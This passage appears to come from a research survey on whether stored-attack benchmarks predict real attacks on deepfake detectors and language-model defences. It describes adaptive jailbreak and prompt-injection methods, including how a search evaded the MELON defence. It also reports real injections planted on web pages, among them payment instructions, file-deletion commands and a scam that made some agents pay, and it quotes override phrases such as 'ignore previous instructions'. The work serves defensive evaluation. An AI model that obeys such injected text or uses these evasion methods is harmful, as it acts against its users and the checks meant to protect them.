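The 14% was measured on stored prompts written by people who had never seen this model. Some of their tactics probably also appeared in the conversations that the researchers mined, since people share and reuse jailbreaks. The researchers mined only conversations with a single prompt and answer, so the training set has no examples of the longer attacks that accounted for most of the red-teamers' successes in the study by Li and colleagues.

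### Attack, ordinary input or time

The fall in AUC on real deepfakes mixes all three causes. Let $\mathrm{AUC}(F,R)$ be a detector's AUC on fakes from source $F$ and genuine items from source $R$. The fall from laboratory to web can then be split into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{AUC}(F_{\text{lab}},R_{\text{lab}})-\mathrm{AUC}(F_{\text{web}},R_{\text{web}})={}&\bigl[\mathrm{AUC}(F_{\text{lab}},R_{\text{lab}})-\mathrm{AUC}(F_{\text{web}},R_{\text{lab}})\bigr]\\&+\bigl[\mathrm{AUC}(F_{\text{web}},R_{\text{lab}})-\mathrm{AUC}(F_{\text{web}},R_{\text{web}})\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

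The first bracket is the effect of using different fakes, and the second is the effect of using different genuine items. Chandra and colleagues report only the two values on the left. The missing value would come from testing a detector on fakes from the web and genuine items from the laboratory. Even that test could mislead, because social media sites compress what people upload, and a detector might respond to the compression instead of the forgery.

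*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) compared political images and videos from social media with laboratory data. The genuine items differed substantially from those in the laboratory data, and the fakes differed even more. Both differences probably affect how well defences built on laboratory data work against real attacks.

*SynthForensics* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the genuine footage. Its researchers trained detectors on synthetic videos and then changed the genuine footage on which the test was based. The AUC of the seven strong detectors stayed between 81% and 96% on laboratory footage and between 83% and 95% on footage of celebrities. Changing the genuine videos alone is therefore not enough to reduce a good detector to chance performance. But these videos came from established research datasets, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which image detectors did substantially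 worse after recompression and resizing, which are routine on social media.

| Study | Different attack | Different ordinary input | Passage of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Isolated | Held fixed | Held fixed |
| Ji and colleagues, real pages | Partly isolated, by comparing brands on and off the list | Measured as false alarms, but not compared with curated data | Partly isolated, by updating the logos |
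| Ji and colleagues, altered logos | Isolated | Held fixed | Held fixed |
| Chandra and colleagues | Mixed with the other two | Mixed with the other two | Hinted at by the results on diffusion videos |
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Partly isolated, by testing on human-written jailbreaks | Varied in training, through the harmless prompts | Not tested |
| *SynthForensics* | Held fixed | Isolated, within research datasets | Not tested |

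Performance can also fall because of a flaw that the laboratory test did not reveal. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to shortcuts, where detectors learned accidental features of a dataset instead of signs of forgery. Such a detector would fail on new data without those features, even if the fakes were no newer or harder to detect.

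Time is the hardest of the three causes to isolate, because new generators, new phone cameras and new habits arrive together. To measure the effect of time alone, researchers would have to test an unchanged detector every year on material collected in the same way. Deepfake-Eval-2024 covers a single year, so it cannot be used for this. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) found that training on older but varied datasets can work better than training only on recent ones.

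## Whether a score on stored attacks predicts the result of a new attack

A deepfake detector can become outdated even when nobody is trying to fool it. Language model defences face attackers who can change their approach after every failure, but developers often report only the defences' results on a stored set of attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether such scores predict the results of new attacks. The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, made new attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr was also the first author of the Gmail study. Carlini had helped to break the image defences of 2018 and 2020, and his co-author Florian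 Tramèr had helped to break those of 2020.

| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text tells the model which instructions to follow | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; Meta SecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
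| Secret knowledge | The system runs a check whose details the attacker doesn't know | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: over 80% |

The rates come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection cannot change such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. These agents can do fewer kinds of task, but because the study left them out, it doesn't show that every known defence fails.

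### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores each by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes the next ones. The four families of attack differ in who or what carries out these steps.

*Gradient* attacks calculate which changes of wording would make the answer the attacker wants more likely, much as projected gradient descent does for pixels. But words can't change by small amounts, and Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks unreliable. They used a gradient attack only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

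In *reinforcement learning*, a language model writes attacks, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per example.

In the *search* attack, a language model writes eight new versions based on a selection of earlier attempts and their results. A second model grades them from 1 to 10, and the best go into a database for later rounds. This attack does not change the weights, and each search could query the target up to 800 times. The fourth family is *human red-teaming*, for which the researchers held a competition.

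Adapting an attack to a defence can raise its success rate, as it did against MELON. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it read. A search that used no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time on the model Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacking model was given a description of the defence, it wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%.

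### From 1% to 99%

The gaps between the success rates of stored and new attacks were largest for two prompting defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks and encounter prompt injections. They report that as few as 1% of the benchmark's stored attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95% of their own new attacks.

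| Model | Stored attack, no defence | Stored attack, Spotlighting | Search, no defence | Search, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% rate was measured on Meta SecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injections. Its rate without Spotlighting was 5%, so the low score is mostly due to the model. On Gemini, Spotlighting stopped hardly any attacks, stored or new. *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents a program for generating new injections, describes the same effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. The stored attack succeeded against that model 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any added defence would have seemed excellent.

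GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the headline figure, because Spotlighting cut the search attack's success against it from 75% to 47%. With about 80 scenarios, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences add no robustness, but this is true only of the other three models. They believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this.

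### What the stored score did predict

The same experiment tested four models without a defence and with each of seven defences, which gives 32 combinations. Grouping these by their score on stored attacks shows roughly whether that score predicts the result of a new attack.

| Stored attacks that succeeded | Combinations | Success of the search attack | Average | Median queries to a first success |
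|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 47% to 89% | 69% | 20 to 110 |
| 1% to 6% | 7 | 61% to 99% | 89% | 37 to 70 |
| 15% to 35% | 13 | 82% to 100% | 95% | 13 to 30 |

A high failure rate on stored attacks reliably predicted a high failure rate on new ones. Every system that failed on at least 15% of stored attacks failed on at least 82% of new ones. Systems that failed on no stored attacks tended to fail on somewhat fewer new ones, but their failure rate could still be 89%. Stored attacks also couldn't be used to distinguish among these systems. No stored attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any defence or without one, while the search for new attacks succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

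This model accounts for eight of the 12 combinations in the first row, so the pattern partly reflects the robustness of one model. But the pattern also appears for Gemini alone. Only PIGuard and MELON brought Gemini's stored rate to 0%, and its search rates were also lowest with these two defences, at 71% and 89%.

Researchers who build defences have found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes a new defence and first tests earlier ones on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The defences that scored best on stored attacks, including PIGuard and MELON, had low attack success rates there, but rates of up to 50.0% when the attacker could revise each injection.

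### A crowd against a single search

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The search attack succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants tried, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

Small chances of success add up over many people, as they do over many tries, so the difference of 31 percentage points does not mean that people are better attackers by that much. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. The competition was somewhat similar, in that between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions against versions of GPT-5 succeeded with a defence in place, depending on the challenge.

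The search, by contrast, ran once per scenario. A second run would raise the overall success rate to 90% if each run had an independent 69% chance of success, but further runs would add nothing if the search always failed on the same nine scenarios. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect repeating the search to help considerably.

Comparing the search with individuals gives a much closer result. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because participants put more effort into some scenarios than others and didn't know about the defences.

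The success rate per submission can also be misleading. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably didn't weaken the model. The rules rewarded the shortest successful text, so people may have resubmitted shorter versions of an attack that already worked, and each version would count as another success. To find out whether anyone can break its system, a company should look at the collective result. Comparing attack methods requires the same number of tries for each.

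### Why stored attacks lose their force

The gap exists partly because developers tune defences to known attacks. RPO optimises its protective text against a collection of earlier attacks, and most of the filters were trained on known jailbreaks and injections. The injections that got past the filters often read like ordinary office notes, with no visible attempt to override the user. A filter can't flag such text without also flagging many real notes.

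Stored sets also contain too little variety. All the AgentDojo rates above come from a single template, so a defence that recognises this one wording scores almost perfectly. Meta SecAlign did much worse on the varied emails from LLMail-Inject than on fixed templates. Its designers report that it failed 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but it failed 96% of the time against the search. *PIArena* (2026), a shared platform for testing defences against prompt injection, also found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

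The age of the stored attacks also matters. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) ran eight earlier public sets against newer models. Against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, no set succeeded more than 1.4% of the time, and five never succeeded. Four of those five (AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) consist largely of undisguised harmful requests, so their score of 0% mainly shows that the models refuse such requests. The researchers then had an AI agent write and revise attack programs, and collected 200 of the resulting prompts. These succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, which the agent had not used as a target.

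An old attack can still work on a new model that processes text similarly to the original target. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models in pairs. It rated two models as more similar the more their internal representations agreed on which harmless prompts are close to one another. In highly similar pairs, jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were always a good guide to what worked on the other. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts made jailbreaks transfer better between the two. A stored set of attacks may therefore overstate the weakness of a model closely related to its original target and understate the weakness of an unrelated one.

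The last suspected cause is leakage. Public attack prompts can end up in the text that developers use for training, so a model may have learned to refuse those exact prompts. WildJailbreak, for example, was published for safety training, and Gautam and colleagues used prompts under that name as a test. They mention contamination as a concern but don't measure it. Researchers could measure this by randomly splitting a new set in two, publishing one half, and testing later models on both. If the models did much better on the public half, leakage would be the likely reason.

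### One prompt, many results

The same prompt can score differently each time it is run, because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. One run can produce a refusal and the next a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues gave each of their models 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten answers to each. A language model graded every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For most prompts all ten grades were the same, but for nearly one in five they ranged from 0 to 1. A researcher who collected only one answer to such a prompt could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success.

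In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without using a jailbreak. The model never failed when it gave one answer per request. When it gave 100, the failure rate was 50% according to a language-model judge and 100% according to a rule that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure. Some of those answers were incoherent or off the subject, so the 100% figure mostly reflects a poor rule.

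The number of tries can reverse a comparison between attacks. On another model, a method that rewrites requests beat one that wraps them in a fictional story by 32 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each method five answers, which also meant cutting the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, and the rewriting method fell 50 points behind.

Randomness also affects which attacks enter a stored set. Suppose a prompt works one time in four. If researchers try it once and it works, they keep it, but it will probably fail when they test it again. Gautam and colleagues' set for the strongest models contains only prompts that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 or another OpenAI model, o4-mini. When they ran the set again, the prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 26.8% against o4-mini. Individual successes were hard to repeat, but the success rate over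 all 200 prompts hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points. Random variation in the answers therefore matters much less for the total than for a single prompt.

A change in the model's instructions can shift the total itself. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, made jailbreaks for seven open models and then replayed them unchanged, varying only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Five system prompts gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable, and had nothing to do with safety. The researchers turned off random word choice, so chance in the answers can't explain the differences.

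One attack on Llama 2 succeeded for 2% of 50 harmful requests with no system prompt and for 58% when the model was told to be conscientious. Giving a model a personality could also make an attack less successful, and in one case the success rate of an attack on Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model more vulnerable than it was by default.

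That count is less alarming than it sounds, because small changes in wording could easily make one of the five personalities score higher. Park and colleagues partly checked this by rewording each personality prompt ten times for one model and attack. The order of the personalities stayed the same, but the rates changed, with the "agreeable" personality going from 6% for the original prompt to an average of 18.4% for its rewordings.

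The models were also small and fairly old. Three of the seven failed on at least 90% of the requests under one attack regardless of the system prompt, which left little room for the failure rate to increase. Still, companies that build products on a model usually write their own system prompt. They can't assume that a score measured without one applies to their product, so they should rerun the stored attacks with the prompt they use.

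### What defenders can reply

Developers of defences can object that Nasr and colleagues set a standard that almost no defence meets. The study assumed attackers with large computing resources and tested whether they could break a defence, not how hard it was. Attack success rates are then near 100% for most defences, so they aren't useful for choosing between them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack had success rates between 89% and 99% against six of the seven defences.

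Success rates from adaptive attacks are also hard to compare across laboratories, because a team that reports a higher rate may be better at attacking. A stored set avoids this problem because every laboratory uses the same attacks.

A stored set also takes little enough effort to run after every update. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stored attacks succeed against a model before an update and 30 succeed after it. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer can examine the new failures, of which there are at least 20, to find out what went wrong. The comparison is useful for this even though a determined attacker could have broken both versions.

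Some defences hold up against new attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI agent that kept revising its attacks over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when developers know exactly which text must stay secret. Writing one that recognises every harmful piece of advice would be much harder.

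Other defences control what an agent can do with outside material. CaMeL, for example, tracks where each piece of information came from. *AutoDojo* argues that rewording an injection can't defeat this design if its rules are correct. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test of such systems against an attacker who knows the rules and may try to forge the source of information or talk the user into approving an action. Testers would report how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, and how often it asks for approval.

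The first of these extra measures would have changed the assessment of PIGuard. PIGuard had the lowest search rate of any defence on Gemini, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

### Newer attacks and the price of success

Testers can keep the advantages of a stored set by replacing its attacks regularly. *AutoDojo* generates new injections for the tasks in AgentDojo, and many defences that stopped the old injections protected much less well against the new ones. The new injections did not always score higher, because the program rejects any that match one it started from and so could not reuse wordings that already worked against weak defences. A tester who wants the worst case should therefore run both the old and the new attacks. New attacks can also be inexpensive to produce. Gautam and colleagues spent about $116 on two sets of 200 prompts.

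Replacing the attacks makes scores from different years hard to compare. A model that fails on 2% of last year's set and 10% of this year's may not have become weaker. A benchmark's makers can keep part of the old set for comparison and report scores on the new attacks separately.

Researchers have also proposed measures that take account of an attacker's effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives full credit to a jailbreak that works on the first query and less to one that needs more. *TRACE* (2026) instead calculates the cost of each success. If an attacker spends $\bar b$ queries per goal on average, counting failures, and succeeds on a share $\mathrm{ASR}$ of the goals, the cost per success and the strength of the defence are

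$$\hat c=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}},\qquad \mathrm{DRI}=\frac{\hat c_{\text{defended}}}{\hat c_{\text{undefended}}}$$

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 80% of goals without the defence, at an average of 20 queries per goal, and on 50% with it, at an average of 200. Each success then takes an average of 25 queries without the defence and 400 with it, so the index is 400/25, or 16. Most of this difference would not be visible from the fall in success rate alone. If a service closes accounts after a few blocked requests, needing 400 queries may be enough to stop most people.

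The index still depends on which attack researchers choose, and a better attack can suddenly lower the cost. An average over all goals can also mislead, because a criminal who needs only one success will pick the easiest goal.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting results for several settings of the same attack. On one model, the best of three versions of a jailbreak method succeeded for 69% of requests, but at least one of the three succeeded for 88%. Collecting repeated answers to the same prompt takes less work. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the rise in measured success comes with the first increases in the number of answers per prompt, so testers can learn a good deal from a moderate number.

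## Whether today's simple attacks predict later ones

When a defence raises the number of queries a successful attack needs from 25 to 400, some attackers will give up and others will look for a better method. Researchers disagree about how many will look for a better one. Most of the attacks researchers have collected are crude, and critics of simulation such as Apruzzese and colleagues use this to guide where defenders should spend money. Supporters of worst-case testing reply that attackers use simple methods only while these work. Once defences improve or there is more to steal, they argue, attackers will switch, and a company that prepared for last year's attacks will have the wrong defences.

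Both sides can agree on what attacks look like today, so the evidence that matters is how attacks change over time. Such evidence is just starting to appear for prompt injection, because several security teams now search the web for injected prompts.

### A rise of 32%

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues also used. A program first picked out pages with well-known wordings, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles that explain prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model judged what each text was for and whether it looked out of place on its page. People then checked the results.

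Most of the injections fell into six groups:

- pranks, such as telling the AI system to change its tone
- guidance for AI summaries, such as a request to add some context
- promotion of a business over its rivals
- attempts to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading
- theft of data
- destruction, such as a command to delete all files on the user's machine

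Google labels the last two groups malicious. It found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example in its post is a site owner's experiment. Security researchers had published working prompts for stealing data in 2025, but Google did not see significant numbers of attacks using them and concludes that attackers had not yet put this research to use at scale. It thinks the file-deleting command is unlikely to succeed.

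Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. The post doesn't give the counts, so readers can't tell whether the increase could be due to chance. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 to 33, since the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{25+33}\approx 7.6$. It could not plausibly explain a rise from 2,500 to 3,300, where the standard deviation would be about 76. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, but they may not be, because one site owner can add the same text to hundreds of pages.

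The archive's size also varies between 2 and 3 billion pages per edition, and growth from 2.3 to 3 billion would by itself produce a rise of about 30%. Google doesn't mention correcting for this.

If the rise is real and continues at the same rate, malicious cases will triple in a year. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) concedes that three months are not a historical series, but argues that the economics also suggest growth, since attacks are getting cheaper and agents are becoming more valuable targets. That is a reason to expect growth, but it does not depend on the results of Google's scan.

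The scan is also poor at detecting when attackers become more skilled. Like any phrase search, it misses unusual wordings, so if every attacker started using them, it would show a decline in attacks.

### Counts that nobody can add together

The same week, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten pages that the company found with four trigger phrases, including "ignore previous instructions". One page contains instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contains instructions to delete what looks like a backup folder.

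Several of these attacks, which Sewani calls weaponised, look harmless. One page asks for a poem about corn. Another tells the AI system not to "spit out the flag" ("flag" is what players of hacking puzzles call the solution). The page that Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated has a code comment labelled "AI funnies" that only tries to make the AI system refuse to answer. The comment may be a joke, as its label suggests, though Sewani takes the label for a disguise.

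Palo Alto Networks, another security company, describes 12 cases and 22 techniques from data that its products collect. The most common aim was to make the AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The company doesn't say how many pages these percentages are based on.

| Source | Where it looked | What it reports | Change over time |
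|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Several editions of Common Crawl | Six groups, without counts | Malicious cases up 32% in three months |
| Khodayari and colleagues | One edition of Common Crawl and two search engines | 15,387 injections | Year-old copies of the affected pages |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its own telemetry | 12 cases, and percentages without a total | None |
| Sewani | Live sites that Forcepoint's telemetry flagged | Ten selected pages | None |

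These sources count different things. Palo Alto Networks found that 37.8% of injections were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found that only about 13% were visible to a human visitor. The two companies' reports also overlap, since both include the page with the $5,000 payment. The reports differ because of which company was looking and where, so a reader who lined them up by date might wrongly conclude that attackers had progressed from pranks to fraud.

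The year-old copies can't provide a growth rate either, because the collection leaves out pages whose owners had removed an injection in the meantime.

Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of 196,682 CVs. This is one of the few counts of injections with a known total. If someone repeats the study on CVs from the same source, comparing the two results will give better evidence of a trend than a percentage reported without a total.

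### Signs of more skilful attacks

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint does see signs of organised tools because the same wording appears on several sites, but people copying a joke from one another would also produce repeated wording.

Palo Alto Networks reported a stronger case in December 2025, a scam ad for "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden prompts meant to make an AI ad checker approve the ad. Some used invisible characters or Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and some repeated the command in other languages. Code on the page assembled others only after a delay, when a quick scan would already have finished. The attacker had numbered and labelled the methods in the page's code.

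Whoever made this page knew far more than a prankster who types "ignore previous instructions". But putting 24 methods on one page suggests that the attacker was guessing which would work. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad checker.

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns with a clearer way to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would find them. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable in cryptocurrency. The other imitated a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

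Zscaler ran its own agent on the first site with 26 models, and four of them paid. On the second site, two models classified the fake service as genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. These results show that the method can work, but they don't show that anyone lost money. They also suggest that phrase searches may miss some attacks, since an attacker can demand a licence fee without mentioning earlier instructions.

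There is little evidence that criminals have adopted a published research attack. In August 2025 researchers showed that a calendar invitation with hidden instructions could make an AI assistant open windows and turn on a boiler in a real flat. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* now lists injections in calendar invitations among the techniques discussed and advertised on closed criminal forums. The sellers may have taken the idea from the research or thought of it independently. An advertisement also doesn't prove that the product works or that anyone has bought it.

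### What spammers did

Spam offers a much longer record, since the trick of adding innocent words to a message is more than twenty years old. To see why it works, take a simple filter that gives each message the score

$$S=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ordinary})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{ordinary})}$$

where $w_i$ are the words in the message, and blocks the message if $S$ is above zero. Suppose an advertisement scores 6. A word that is 1.5 times as common in ordinary mail as in spam lowers the score by about 0.4, so 15 such words are enough to get the advertisement through. The spammer can pick them from any ordinary email, without a gradient or a single query.

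Spammers had no reason to add these words unless filters were counting words, so they clearly did respond to the defence. But their response was simple, and spammers were still using it in 2026, as Barracuda's padded emails show.

Search engines faced similar attacks. Website owners were hiding white keywords on a white background 25 years ago to improve their rankings, according to Search Engine Journal. In July 2026 a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut used tiny white type to hide an instruction to AI systems in a court filing, and the court sanctioned him for it.

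Spammers adapted when defences changed, as supporters of worst-case testing expect, but they moved to the next easy method, as the critics would have predicted. Spam may be a poor guide to more profitable crimes, though, because each message earns very little.

### When a better attack pays

The cost argument from the case for studying real attackers can be turned around to ask when an attacker should invest in skill. Suppose an attack reaches $n$ systems and each success earns $v$. A simple method costs nothing to develop and succeeds with probability $p_s$. A skilled method costs $F$ to develop and succeeds with probability $p_k$. If running costs are the same, the skilled method earns more when

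$$n\,v\,(p_k-p_s)>F$$

Suppose 100,000 agents read a page running a scam like the $3 licence key (all figures except the price are invented). A simple injection that fools 1% of them earns $3,000, and a better one that fools 5% earns $15,000, so the better one is worth developing if it costs less than the extra $12,000. If defenders block the simple injection completely but the better one still works, that limit rises to $15,000. The attacker's incentive hardly changes because the simple injection earned little. If it had fooled 4% of agents, the same defence would have raised the limit from $3,000 to $15,000.

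So a new defence should push attackers towards more skilled attacks mainly where simple ones were working well. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, models rarely followed real injections. For attacks like these, growth in $n$ and $v$ is likely to matter more than better defences. Google similarly attributes the lack of serious attacks so far to the fact that AI systems that followed an injection often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects the scale and sophistication of attacks to grow now that systems are more capable.

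Defences are improving, but unevenly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark in which an attacker gets 15 attempts. The attacker's chance of success was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who plants an injection on a website can profit from any visiting agent that follows it. As long as many of those agents use weaker models, the attacker has little reason to change methods when the best model improves.

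### Whether AI makes skilled work cheap

The remaining term is $F$, the cost of developing a skilled attack. Much of it used to be expert labour, such as the work of breaking the image defences of 2018 and 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 textbook versions, which teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse. The model receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on pixel changes, and has to alter the images within that limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

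The conference version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), adds results for a newer model and for the strongest combination of agents.

| Attacker | Textbook defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the textbook versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. A test that used only the textbook versions would not have shown most of that progress.

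The agent first had to run the defence in a usable form, then obtain a gradient, then take a single gradient step, and finally carry out a full projected gradient descent attack. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first stage, before it had begun to attack. None of the models tested in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that the old library didn't have.

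Better programming skills should remove many of these failures. Defences whose gradients did not help the attack were a harder problem. Carlini and colleagues report that the model never found the right repair in these cases, although finding such repairs is the skill that defines an adaptive attack.

The models in the table are more than a year old, so their scores are best read as a minimum for what AI can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes research agents that developed new white-box attacks on language models. These attacks beat all 30-plus existing methods in the comparison and also worked on other models and tasks.

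The attacks were also cheap. Carlini and colleagues paid between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees per defence, depending on the model. At the lowest price and a 13% success rate, that is about $4 per broken defence. This excludes the researchers' work in building the agent. Also, an attacker who needs to break one particular defence can't substitute an easier one.

Both studies also let the agents examine the target and measure after every attempt how close they had come, which criminals often can't do. Someone attacking a spam filter like Facebook's gets neither the model nor a score. Automation therefore helps attackers most against systems they can download and test in private, such as antivirus software or a model with public weights. Defenders can use the same agents to test their systems before attackers do.

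AI also makes crude attacks easier to produce, as it did for the padded emails, so attackers may use it to launch more attacks instead of more skilled ones. Reports differ on what they have chosen so far. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift towards using generative AI on an industrial scale, based partly on the group's investigations of break-ins. Sophos, whose researchers read underground forums, finds that only a limited number of criminals have made generative AI part of their tools, though offers to hire AI specialists have increased since January 2026. The two companies may be watching different criminals, and using AI to write scams differs from attacking an AI model.

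### What would change each side's mind

People who plan around today's simple attacks should reconsider if a service blocks those attacks and its losses soon come from methods that required a search or knowledge of the defence. They should also reconsider if investigators of real thefts start finding the data-stealing prompts that researchers published in 2025.

People who expect attackers to become more skilful need to make a forecast that could turn out wrong. Google expects growth in "the near future" but gives no date or amount, so no observation could refute its forecast. A testable forecast would be, for example, that by the end of 2027 at least one in ten confirmed thefts through AI agents will involve a published research method. If agents handle large sums for two years, skilled attacks keep working in tests, and investigators still find only crude attacks, these forecasters have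 overestimated how quickly attackers adapt.

Neither side can support its view with the current counts. Someone would have to repeat the search under the same rules, publish the number of cases found and pages searched, and include a random sample of inputs that the detectors had let through. To separate the effect of a defence from a general trend, researchers could compare a service that introduced it with a similar one that didn't. Suppose the share of skilled attacks rises from 2% to 12% at the service with the defence and from 2% to 7% at the other. The defence would then account for about five of the ten percentage points, provided that unskilled attackers hadn't moved from the first service to the second.
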